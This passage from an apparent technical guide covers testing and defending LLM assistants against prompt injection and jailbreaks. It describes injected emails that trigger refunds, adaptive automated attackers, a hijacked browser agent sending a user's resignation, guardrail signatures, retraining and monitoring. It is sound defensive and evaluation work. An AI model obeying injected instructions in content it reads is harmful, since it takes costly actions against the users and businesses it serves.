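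The variant set starts from a transferable finding, such as "outside text contains instructions for an assistant to pay money", and changes whatever an attacker could change, including the wording, language, entry point and tool name. If all the attacks in the set fail, the defences cover that class of attack to the extent that the variants represent it. Engineers tend to write variants that resemble the original, so the set should include some written by other people.

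The held-out set contains attacks from a source whose work A's engineers have not seen, such as outside testers. If these attacks fail, A has some evidence that similar unseen attacks would also fail. The evidence is weaker for an adaptive attacker, who would change the attack after seeing how A responds.

### Adding a finding to the tests

Suppose the engineers have confirmed the second email, which named the refund tool and succeeded in 12 of 20 runs. They add the exact email to the replay set. If they believe the technique also works elsewhere, they write variants of it for the variant set. The email cannot go into the held-out set, because the people who build the defences have already read it. Nearly everything A finds in its own logs is excluded from that set for the same reason.

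Next, they write a check for whether the attack caused the harmful effect. For this email, the attack succeeds if the dummy payment service accepts a refund for the order. *ASEval* (2026) notes that security failures in agents are irreversible side effects of tool calls rather than harmful text, so checking the assistant's wording can miss them.

Checks on text can also count failed attacks as successes. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 simulated tasks. Their main check counted 108 successes in 945 contests, while a broader search of the output for forbidden text counted 152. Some of the extra cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. In one task, a list of action items counted as a success if it contained a certain account number, even when the item was about investigating the suspicious transfer.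 Another check, meant to ignore refusals, could also discard real leaks of an email address because it matched a word in the address's domain.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare a success the engineers need to detect, and 59 failures in a row are enough for the 5% bound calculated earlier. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times each against the model they had originally worked against, only 67.2% of the replays succeeded. A team that ran each sequence once would have wrongly counted about a third of them as fixed.

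The finding's record already lists the changes that call for a retest. The engineers now decide which tests each change triggers:

- A new model version, reasoning setting or system prompt can affect every attack, so all the sets run again.
- A change to the refund tool triggers the replays and variants that aim at a refund.
- A new data source needs new variants that arrive through it, since the old ones all use other entry points.
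- A new filter or threshold requires all the attacks and a fresh test on ordinary mail.

Finally, they decide which test results will block a release, separately for each kind of harm, because a model with a good average can still have a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results in Jain and colleagues' tests. But in a larger follow-up on one task, attackers got Opus to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 of 60 for GPT-5.4. In a task about accepting conference papers, attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

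Tests also need a limit on how many ordinary requests a filter blocks, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking everything. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) ran injection detectors on harmless tool results from AgentDojo. One detector, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the results, including a plain confirmation that a password had changed. These false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the users' tasks, because a task uses several tool results and one false alarm is enough to stop it.

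### Why a fixed list understates the risk

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated applications. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in the office workspace. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had not used. The new attacks also worked without adaptation in the bank, travel and Slack applications.

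The model is now old, so the 81% is weak evidence about current models. The gap is still relevant to A, because a team that tested only the known attacks would have reported 11%.

CAISI also measured repeated attempts on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average reached only 80% because the chance of success varied, and some attacks kept failing when repeated. A's engineers therefore have to repeat each attack to measure the risk of repeated attempts, because they can't work it out from an average.

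In CAISI's repetition test, the attack stayed the same. Jain and colleagues let the attacker learn. In each contest, the attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could read the target's earlier answers before it wrote the next attempt. The target saw each attempt in a fresh session. Three models served as both attackers and targets, with 315 contests per target. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round:

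| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The totals were still rising at round 15, where the organisers stopped to save computing costs.

More attempts alone would raise these figures somewhat, so Jain and colleagues ran a separate comparison on three of the tasks. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the answers won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see this history won none. Learning from the answers evidently matters a great deal, although the sample is small and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

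The target's memory also matters. In another comparison, attackers won 57.4% of contests against targets that started afresh each time and 31.5% against targets that remembered earlier attempts. The higher figure is more relevant if A's assistant handles every email in a new session. None of these contests involved real tools, so the percentages are not estimates of how often attacks on A's assistant would succeed.

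A fixed list of attacks is especially misleading after a change of model. Suppose a company replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.4 and replays the attacks that had worked on Gemini. In Jain and colleagues' data, such attacks succeeded in 73.7% of replays on Gemini and 5.3% on GPT-5.4, about a fourteenfold difference. Attackers that could adapt won 16.8% of contests against Gemini and 9.5% against GPT-5.4, less than a twofold difference. The replays exaggerate the gain because the list contains only attacks that worked on the old model.

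### Automated attackers that work on several targets

A company can reuse the model that writes attacks instead of the attacks themselves. Researchers train the model on one target, where it learns what tends to work. They then give it a new target and task, and it writes attacks for that case, with different text each time.

*Climbing the Hill*, which has the most current figures, tested an attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra on six other models without changing it. Given ten tries per case, the attacker succeeded in 21.8% of cases on Gemini-3.6-flash, the lowest rate, and 95.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash, the highest. On GPT-6-Luna it succeeded in 47.3%. A standard fixed attack text, given one try per case, succeeded in 3.6% of cases on one of the six models and never on the other five. The difference remains large when the trained attacker also gets one try, since it then succeeded in 6.6%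 to 71.4% of cases, depending on the model.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) found a similar effect for jailbreaks on two older open models. An attacker that had learned on Llama-3-70B succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on Mistral-7B, compared with 25.2% for random combinations of known requests and tactics. An attacker that had learned on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random combinations. The reused attackers' success rates were 98% of those of attackers trained on the target itself for Mistral-7B, and 56% for Llama-3-70B. As with individual attacks, more carried over from the harder target to the easier one. Another language model judged these results and may have made mistakes.

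Attackers also differ in what they find. For each target in Jain and colleagues' contests, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best model alone, though they also had three times as many contests. A's engineers could use one automated attacker while building their defences and keep a different one for the held-out test. If they use the same attacker for both, the test mostly measures how well the defences handle the kinds of input that attacker tends to find.

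### How OpenAI tested its own browser agent

OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent after the company's own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker placed a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

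OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks it had found and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company has an advantage over outsiders because its attacker can read the agent's internal reasoning after each simulated attempt. It also says that some attack strategies had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI made these findings about one product before anyone was known to have used them against customers, and turned them into defences for all Atlas users.

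The account gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved". Outside experts regard the risks as "a feature not a bug", according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported that a stronger attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of an earlier prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for human testers. Attacks refined on a test copy can also work on the live deployment. After practising on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, the attacker got the real machine to cut a price and cancel another customer's order.

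OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The test used new scenarios with the same attacker the model had been trained against. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* was tested on two other GPT-5.6 models, and succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The two results are not directly comparable, since the models, the type of injection and the number of tries differ, but they suggest that resistance to the attacker used in training is poor evidence of resistance to another one.

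### A test plan for shop A

The following plan is invented, and the limits would depend on how much money an improper refund can cost A.

| Test set | Contents | Runs | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays | 10 attacks that once worked on A | 59 each, 590 in total | Any improper refund |
| Variants | 4 classes of attack with 15 variants each | 10 each, 600 in total | More than 3 improper refunds in any class |
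| Held-out attacks | 60 attacks from outside testers | 5 each, 300 in total | More than 3 attacks that succeed at least once |
| Ordinary requests | 300 customer emails | 1 each, 300 in total | More than 6 wrongly handled emails |

The 1,790 runs take about an hour and a half at 30 seconds each, ten at a time. An attack that still works 1% of the time has a 55% chance of failing in all 59 of its replay runs, in which case the test would miss it. A should therefore also test the refund tool's own limits directly, as Chawla and Koul do.

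Suppose the replays, variants and ordinary requests pass, but 6 of the 60 held-out attacks succeed. The release is blocked. The engineers read the attacks, add all 60 to the training data of A's filter, and run the test again:

| Test | Attacks that succeed | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 attacks before the repair | 6 (10%) | How often unseen attacks of this kind work |
| The same 60 after the filter has trained on them | 0 (0%) | Whether the filter stops attacks it has already seen |
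| 60 new attacks from the same testers | 5 (8%) | How often unseen attacks of this kind work |

If the engineers stopped after the second test, they would report that the rate had fallen from 10% to zero. The third test shows almost no improvement, and the change from 6 to 5 could easily be chance. The original 60 attacks are still useful as replays, but they can no longer provide evidence about unseen attacks.

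The held-out set can lose its value as a test if engineers use it to choose between versions of the filter, even if no attack enters the training data. Suppose they try 20 versions, each of which really lets through 10% of such attacks, and keep the one with the best held-out result. If the results vary independently, the best version has a 95% chance of letting through 3 or fewer of the held-out attacks and passing A's limit.

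One solution is to ask the outside testers for 180 attacks and have somebody outside the engineering team keep them in three batches of 60. The engineers learn only how many attacks succeeded until they need to read a batch to fix something. That batch then moves to the replay set, and the next test uses a new one. All rewordings of one attack should go into the same batch.

A has less control over a filter it buys, since the vendor may have trained it on the public attacks A uses for testing. Liu found that PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a public benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on each benchmark, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

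However, training on the attacks used in a test does not always raise the score. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside longer tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. The form of the input seems to matter more than the attack's wording. The score of A's repaired filter would be the most likely to be inflated, because the filter would be tested on the same attacks, in the same email format, that it was trained on.

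## Using findings in monitoring and blocking

Once an assistant is live, software can use findings to block inputs and actions that match a known attack, or to monitor them by letting them through and alerting somebody. A wrong block can make shop A miss an honest customer's email, while a wrong alert takes up a few minutes of an employee's time, so A can use looser rules for monitoring than for blocking.

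Many companies buy a guardrail, a detection and blocking layer around a model's inputs and outputs. The vendor has to turn news of an attack into protection that suits many different customers. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this.

### From a report to an analyst's queue

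Suppose a security blog describes an email like the second one at shop A, in which outside text contains an instruction for an assistant to issue a refund. Every night, Cisco's software collects such posts from the past day, along with new research papers, vulnerability databases and vendors' threat reports. Analysts can add other sources by hand, including Cisco's own research. The software removes duplicates and gives each item a priority score. Items above a threshold go to an analyst, and the rest go into an archive.

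A language model drafts a report for the analyst on how the attack works, its published success rate, the affected models and possible ways to detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the original source and looks for legitimate inputs that a rule might flag by mistake. They also compare the attack with earlier ones, because an existing rule may already catch it.

The priority score is:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

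- T is the average priority of the attack techniques. Indirect prompt injection ranks high because attackers use it often and it can do serious damage.
- M is the average priority of the affected models or applications. The most advanced models rank high because they are likelier targets.
- S is the credibility of the source. Preprints get a lower score because nobody has peer-reviewed them and some describe theoretical attacks.
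- E is the ease of implementation. It combines how easily and how probably attackers could use the attack, whether a signature could detect it, and whether data or code is available for training a detector.

The score runs from 0 to 5. If the blog post gets T = 4, M = 2, S = 3 and E = 4, its priority is (4 + 1 + 3 + 2) / 3, or about 3.3.

The score gives techniques twice as much weight as the affected models. That suits a vendor whose customers run many different models, since a technique may reappear on a model that the original report did not mention. But the score only helps analysts prioritize their work. It does not estimate whether the attack would succeed on a particular customer's system, which depends heavily on the model, as the transfer studies found.

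Source credibility carries as much weight as technique. An attack with T, M and E all at 5 scores 3.7 if its source has a credibility of 1. An attack with all three at 3 gets the same score if its source has a credibility of 5. Researchers often publish new attacks as preprints first, so this weighting could delay Cisco's response to some of them. The E term also favours attacks that a signature can detect, so an attack with no recurring wording gets a lower score even if it is just as dangerous.

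Because the terms are added, an attack on an unimportant model can still rank near the top. With M at 0 and everything else at 5, the score is 4.2. If shop A used the formula for its own queue, it should first check which attacks it is exposed to, and score only those whose required entry point and tool it has.

The definitions of M and T also overlap. Swanda and colleagues define T as "models and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures), although M already covers models. They then explain the weights as if T covered only techniques. If T does include models, the affected model counts for more than its half weight.

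### Writing a YARA rule and testing it on stored prompts

The analyst decides that the blog's email has enough recurring text for a YARA rule. Malware researchers created YARA to identify malicious files by patterns in their content. A rule lists pieces of text, bytes or regular expressions (patterns that match many similar strings), and a condition states which combination triggers it. For this email, a rule could look like this, with placeholders for the attacker's text:

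```
rule OutsideTextOrdersRefund
{
    meta:
        author = "Vendor"
        version = "1.0"

    strings:
        $order = "PLACEHOLDER: PHRASE FROM THE ATTACK" nocase
        $tool1 = "PLACEHOLDER: NAME OF A REFUND TOOL" nocase
        $tool2 = /PLACEHOLDER: PATTERN FOR SIMILAR NAMES/ nocase

    condition:
        $order and any of ($tool*)
}
```

The word "nocase" makes the rule ignore capitalization. The condition requires both the phrase and at least one tool name. An attacker could avoid the rule at A by leaving out the tool name, but the attack then rarely works there.

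Unlike NOVA, YARA doesn't compare meanings or use a language model, so it always returns the same result for the same text. Cisco uses YARA for immediate protection while slower work on its trained detectors continues.

Before releasing a new set of rules, Cisco scans all the prompts in its database with it and compares the matches with those of the old set. The database includes public datasets, attacks that Cisco generated, and prompts from customers who allow this. Suppose a new rule flags 90 stored prompts that the old rules let through: 70 attacks and 20 honest messages about refunds. The analyst can then narrow the rule before it affects any customer.

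The scan can't show how often the rule will be wrong at a particular company. Customers who keep their prompts private may write differently from those in the database, and live traffic usually contains a much smaller share of attacks than a security company's collection.

Next, Cisco tests the complete guardrail, including the new rule, by rerunning a large set of prompts in a staging environment, a copy of the live system that serves no customers. The test is quick and takes little computation because the trained detectors have not changed, so the software can reuse their stored scores and run only the new rule. If the results are acceptable, Cisco releases the rule to some customers first, then gradually to the rest.

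### Shadow running and rollback

In shadow running, a new version of the guardrail processes the same live traffic as the current version, but only the current version can block anything. Engineers compare the two sets of decisions to see what the new version would have changed.

Suppose travel agency B uses the guardrail and receives 50,000 emails during a week of shadow running. The current version flags 60 and the new one flags 210, with 55 emails in common. The engineers read the 155 emails that only the new version flagged and the 5 that only the current version flagged. If 140 of the 155 are ordinary requests to cancel a trip, the new version is not ready for B. Those requests still reached B because the new version was not yet blocking anything, but this also means B had no protection from the new attack that week unless the current version already catches it.

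Cisco makes shadow running optional for YARA rules because their effects are easier to predict. It is a standard step for a retrained detector because retraining can change verdicts on inputs unrelated to the new attack, so the whole process takes several days to several weeks.

Cisco never edits a released version of its guardrail. It installs each new version beside the old ones and gradually moves customers to it. If the new version blocks legitimate work, Cisco can roll it back by sending the customer's requests to the previous version again, without rebuilding anything. Rollback also restores the old version's weaknesses, and it cannot recover the business a customer lost in the meantime.

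Security companies have good reason to prepare for this. Swanda and colleagues cite a 2010 McAfee update that locked up Windows XP computers and a 2012 Sophos update that made the company's antivirus software treat its own updater as malware.

### Retraining the detectors

The blog's email also becomes training data. Cisco's engineers add the technique to a program that applies known attack methods to a list of harmful goals, producing many different attacks. The trained detectors can then learn the technique before enough real examples have appeared. Cisco tests the retrained detector against stored prompts, and analysts adjust the YARA rules to correct any systematic errors they find. Cisco then runs the changes in shadow mode and releases them gradually.

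Wrong labels can make a detector less accurate and its test results unreliable. If labellers mark 1% of legitimate prompts as attacks, engineers cannot use those labels to confirm a false positive rate of 0.1%. Cisco combines labels from people, signatures, the original datasets and several language models. People review borderline cases and check whether the automatic labels are drifting from human judgement.

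Swanda and colleagues write that use by business customers has validated the system. But they work for Cisco, and they publish no detection rate, false positive rate or time from first report to released rule. Their account describes a sensible process but doesn't show how well it protects customers.

### Learning from one example of each attack

There are measurements for one part of this process, learning from a few observed attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly train defences against each whole class, instead of trying to build a defence that no attack can beat. They tested this idea with six jailbreak strategies:

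- rewriting a request repeatedly with the help of another model
- placing the request inside another task
- telling the model to change its rules
- filling the prompt with examples of compliance
- leading up to the request over several messages
- encoding the request

For each strategy, the defence received a small number of successful attacks. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants, keeping the strategy and changing the harmful request. The researchers used the results in five kinds of defence:

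- regular expressions written by a language model
- a guard model, which screens prompts before the main model reads them, fine-tuned on the attacks
- a simple classifier based on embeddings
- a guard model that sees the five most similar known attacks beside each new prompt
- extra text added to the user's prompt to counteract the attack

The fine-tuned guard model worked best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, averaged over three target models. The alterations included a different encoding, a different surrounding task or more examples. The share of the original success rate that remained was about sixteen times as large for altered attacks as for similar ones.

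Regular expressions also cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 15 after one example, but they lost much more of their effectiveness when the attacks were altered. This supports Cisco's use of text patterns for immediate protection and trained detectors for the longer term, although a language model wrote the patterns in this experiment and analysts write Cisco's.

When the guard model was fine-tuned without the variants, similar and altered attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. In the runs without variants, the researchers repeated the observed attacks until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from more varied attacks rather than a larger training set.

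All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues call the increase minimal for the fine-tuned guard model. They set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged, so the comparison with the original system is reasonably fair. But the harmless prompts in both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The guard may have learned what WildChat prompts look like, so shop A could see more refusals on its own mail.

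The gap between 240-fold and 15-fold shows that protection learned from one attack carries over to altered versions, but less well than to close copies. It doesn't measure how well signatures transfer between deployments, because the researchers changed the attacks but kept the same target models, and their tests included no shop tools or customer emails. They also chose the alterations themselves, whereas an adaptive attacker would keep trying new ones until one worked.

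Rapid response also can't begin until an attack has happened and someone has noticed it. If shop A limits refunds to small amounts, it can afford to lose a few while it learns, but it can't take the same approach to an attack that could expose its whole customer database in one answer. Peng and colleagues likewise consider rapid response insufficient for dangerous information where a single answer could cause great harm.

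### Later systems that keep learning

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained a detector every week on its own labels, with no human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with human labels. Retraining this way worked because people were gradually changing existing jailbreaks. If a detector doesn't recognise a completely new attack, it will label the attack harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

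Piet and colleagues added a second method to find new attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, combines the jailbreak with other harmful requests, and checks whether a model now answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds that the detector had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically. They assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so the 0.3% is probably too low for a determined attacker.

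Companies now use similar methods in their products. According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it introduced for more capable models, include rapid response. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of live use, describing a guardrail made by the Chinese security company Sangfor.

Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, including harmless ones on the same subject or in the same style. The software tests these on the current guardrail, keeps all the examples the guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the easy ones, and trains a new version. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's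 manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

For threats that don't look like attacks, the software measures how far each new conversation is from what the guardrail has already seen:

s(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) between x and its 10 nearest training examples

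The method keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data and groups similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, a person decides whether it is a new threat, a harmless change in how customers write, or noise. The method could miss a carefully targeted attack that appears only once.

The company measured its results largely on its own traffic, so Ming and colleagues also tested three published attacks not used in training. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 and includes *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an earlier system that updates itself when it detects unusual prompts.

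| Published attack | Sangfor before the updates | Sangfor after six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 74.8 | 94.0 | 84.0 |
| Role-play | 82.2 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 71.5 | 92.4 | 85.3 |

The gains are large, but the role-play result is weak evidence for continual learning because Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a free guardrail that received no updates, scored 97.8 on the same attack. The improvement on classical Chinese is stronger evidence, since the best guardrail without updates reached only 79.4. AdaptiveGuard did much worse on two new categories of misinformation because the text looked ordinary and did not trigger an update.

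After a bank noticed that Sangfor's shared guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling, Sangfor trained it to catch them. But a betting company might consider some of those requests normal business. A vendor that uses one customer's finding to protect all its customers needs to state which customers the protection applies to or let customers switch it off.

### Monitoring what a deployment does

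A shared signature matches attacks that other people have seen. Shop A can also monitor its own assistant for actions that should not happen, whatever the wording of the email that caused them. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies need this monitoring because testers can only try attacks they have thought of, and guardrails usually check one input or action at a time. Automated attackers that run after every update make testing less dependent on what testers think of, but they still run against a test copy that may differ from the live system.

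Zhang and colleagues propose dozens of signals, and several would suit A:

- Unusual amounts. If a payment tool normally handles less than $1,000, the software blocks a much larger call. A could set its limit from past refunds.
- Unusual sequences of tool calls. A's assistant normally looks up the order before it issues a refund. A refund immediately after reading an email, with no lookup, is suspicious.
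- Too many tool calls for one request. This can reveal an attack that makes the assistant repeat an action or waste money on expensive tools.
- A mismatch in permissions. Someone who may only ask about an order should not be able to cause a refund through the assistant.
- Changes to memory. A log of who changed an entry, and which later answers used it, can connect a refund to a false rule planted a week earlier.
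- Quick reversals by staff. If employees often cancel refunds soon after the assistant issues them, something is going wrong even if no alarm has sounded.

A can plant test records, such as an order that no customer ever placed. Nobody has an honest reason to request a refund for it, so any attempt deserves attention. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related method for services with several customers. The operator puts a unique invented string into one customer's data and searches for it in the answers given to other customers. If the string appears, the service has mixed up different customers' data.

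These checks work best just before a tool acts. If the software examines a refund call before the payment goes out, it can prevent the harm even if the email has already fooled the model. An alert after the payment can only help A recover the money or prevent the next attack.

Suppose A receives 100 malicious emails, and the shared text rule stops 70. If the other 30 succeed 60% of the time, the assistant makes 18 improper refund calls. A second check that blocks refunds when no parcel has been returned stops 16 of them. The other two came from people who had returned something but asked for more than they had paid. A limit based on the price of each order would stop those.

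Each check has gaps. A refund limit does not stop an assistant from revealing a customer's address. A new refund process can make normal tool sequences look suspicious, so A has to update what it treats as normal after such a change. Zhang and colleagues do not test their signals, and it is unknown how many attacks each would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They suggest running fixed checks that need little compute first and using a language model only for unclear cases, because examining every step with a model would slow down the application.

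### What shop A could pass to travel agency B

B has booking tools instead of a refund tool. It could still use some of A's monitoring but would have to rebuild most of it.

| Signal at A | What A can send | What B has to add |
|---|---|---|
| An email gives orders to the assistant | The text rule | A test on its own mail |
| A refund is unusually large | The idea of limiting costly actions | A limit for booking changes |
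| A refund follows an email with no order lookup | The general sequence: outside text, then a costly action, with no check between them | The names of its tools and its own checks |
| One email causes many tool calls | The measure, tool calls per email | Its own normal range |
| Someone requests a refund for a planted order | The method | A planted booking |

Only the text rule is ready for B to try. Shop C, which has the same tools as A, could also copy the sequence check if its tools have the same names and its staff handle refunds the same way. Neither company should receive A's actual planted orders, because an attacker who learned of them could avoid them.

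A's local monitoring can also produce transferable findings. If its refund check stops an email that no text rule had caught, A's engineers can study the email, write a new rule, and send it to B and C, even though the refund check itself works only at A.

### Keeping corrupted examples out

In 2026, *Rapid Poison* showed that attackers can feed corrupted examples into systems that learn from observed attacks. This could make a guardrail block honest customers or miss real attacks, so a company should protect its training data as carefully as the guardrail itself.

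The first safeguard is a provenance record of where each example came from, who labelled it and which variants the software generated from it. If a source turns out to be unreliable, engineers can remove its examples and everything derived from them. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking for sudden increases in new material, near-duplicates and sources that contribute an unusually large share. If one account supplied 300 of 400 new examples, A should examine those 300 before training. Even a cryptographically signed public feed needs checking, because a signature proves who sent an example but not that it is correct.

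People should also confirm a threat before the system learns from it. Ming and colleagues keep this step at Sangfor to make the process harder to corrupt. The weekly retraining in *JailbreaksOverTime* has no such step, so it takes less work but is easier to corrupt. Reviewers should read a sample of the generated training data as well as the original reports, and someone other than the submitter should approve each example.

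Finally, A needs to test both the old and new guardrails before each release on a fixed set of legitimate emails that never enters the training data. With 2,000 emails and no false alarms, A can be 95% confident that the false positive rate on similar mail is below about 0.15%. A should also check the results for each language, subject and format. If 20 of the emails are in Spanish and the new guardrail blocks all of them, the overall false positive rate rises by only one percentage point, but customers who write in Spanish can no longer reach the shop.

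A's replay set can also show when a guardrail has started to miss known attacks. Sangfor releases a version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because the loss is measured against the previous version, six updates could in theory lose 30 points without breaking the rule. Sangfor's scores did not fall this way in practice, but also comparing each version with a fixed starting point would prevent it. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model rather than from the previous version, so if a bad example gets into the training data, engineers can delete it and retrain without keeping what the guardrail learned from it.

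## How defences come to fit one target too closely

Every time shop A turns an attack into a rule or retrains its filter, its defences become more closely fitted to what it has already seen. A wants some of this, because it only has to protect its own assistant. But a defence overfits if it performs well on the attacks or system its builders used and worse on others. Overfitting can happen in four ways, and each needs its own test.

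| What the defence fits too closely | Cause | Visible sign | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of known attacks | The builders used a few attacks that share the same words | Reworded attacks get through, and honest mail with those words raises alarms | The same attacks in new words, and harmless mail in the old words |
| One model version | The builders tuned the defence to the way one model reacts | Results change after a model update, although the mail has not changed | The same attacks on both models, with and without the defence |
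| One application's normal traffic | The defence learned what is normal from one company at one time | False alarms rise, or detection falls, in a new season, language or business | Attacks and harmless traffic from other periods and applications |
| The test suite | The builders kept whatever raised the score on the same tests | The score improves, but results in live use do not | New attacks and harmless mail from people who have not seen the suite |

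### The wording of known attacks

Suppose A trains a filter on variants of its two malicious emails, and most of the variants contain "ignore" or "cancel". The engineers then test the filter on three sets of 100 new emails. It flags 97 attacks in the old style, but only 52 attacks written by someone who has read a description of the technique and not the original emails. It also flags 31 honest emails that contain "cancel", a word a shop's customers use every day.

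In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a public test for the second kind of error. They ranked words by how often they appear in injections and in ordinary prompts, then selected those that ranked much higher in injections. A language model and three people removed unsuitable words, leaving 113. The same model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of them. Four free detectors each classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

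Newer guardrails do much better on these sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%, and two other guardrails flagged none. The sentences include no attacks, so these figures don't measure how many attacks each guardrail misses.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), removing the trigger words cut the rejection rate of ProtectAI's second detector from 53.9% to 23.8%. More than half of its rejections therefore depended on those words.

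### One model version

A's system prompt warns the assistant not to follow instructions in emails. The engineers tried a dozen versions of this warning and kept the one that worked best on their model. A then changes to a new model, and the engineers run the same attacks 100 times in each configuration:

| Model | Attack success rate without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 6% |
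| New | 24% | 20% |

On its own, the new model resists these attacks better than the old one, but the warning hardly helps any more. The last column alone makes the new model look easier to fool, but that difference of four points could be chance. The engineers should try new warnings on the new model before they consider going back to the old one.

Google DeepMind found changes of this kind between versions of Gemini. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested several defences on two versions of Gemini 1.5. The attacker tried to make the assistant email a user's passport number to a stranger. For one of their automated attack methods, the highest success rates were:

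| Defence | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 89.0% | 14.6% |
| Special markers throughout the outside text | 3.0% | 33.4% |
| Another model paraphrases the outside text | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The examples work better than the markers on Pro, but a team that had tested only on Flash would have rejected them. Paraphrasing looks reliable on both Flash and Pro, but on Gemini 2.0 all three defences were only marginally successful. The Gemini 2.0 tests used a calendar instead of email, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. Shi and colleagues conclude that each new version needs a new evaluation.

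### One application's normal traffic

A's filter was trained on customer mail from spring. In December, many people ask about gifts that somebody else bought, and the false positive rate rises from 0.3% to 2%. At 10,000 emails a day, that is 200 false alarms instead of 30. The filter still catches as many attacks as before, so a test that contains only attacks would miss the problem. A can find the problem by testing on mail from every month of the previous year.

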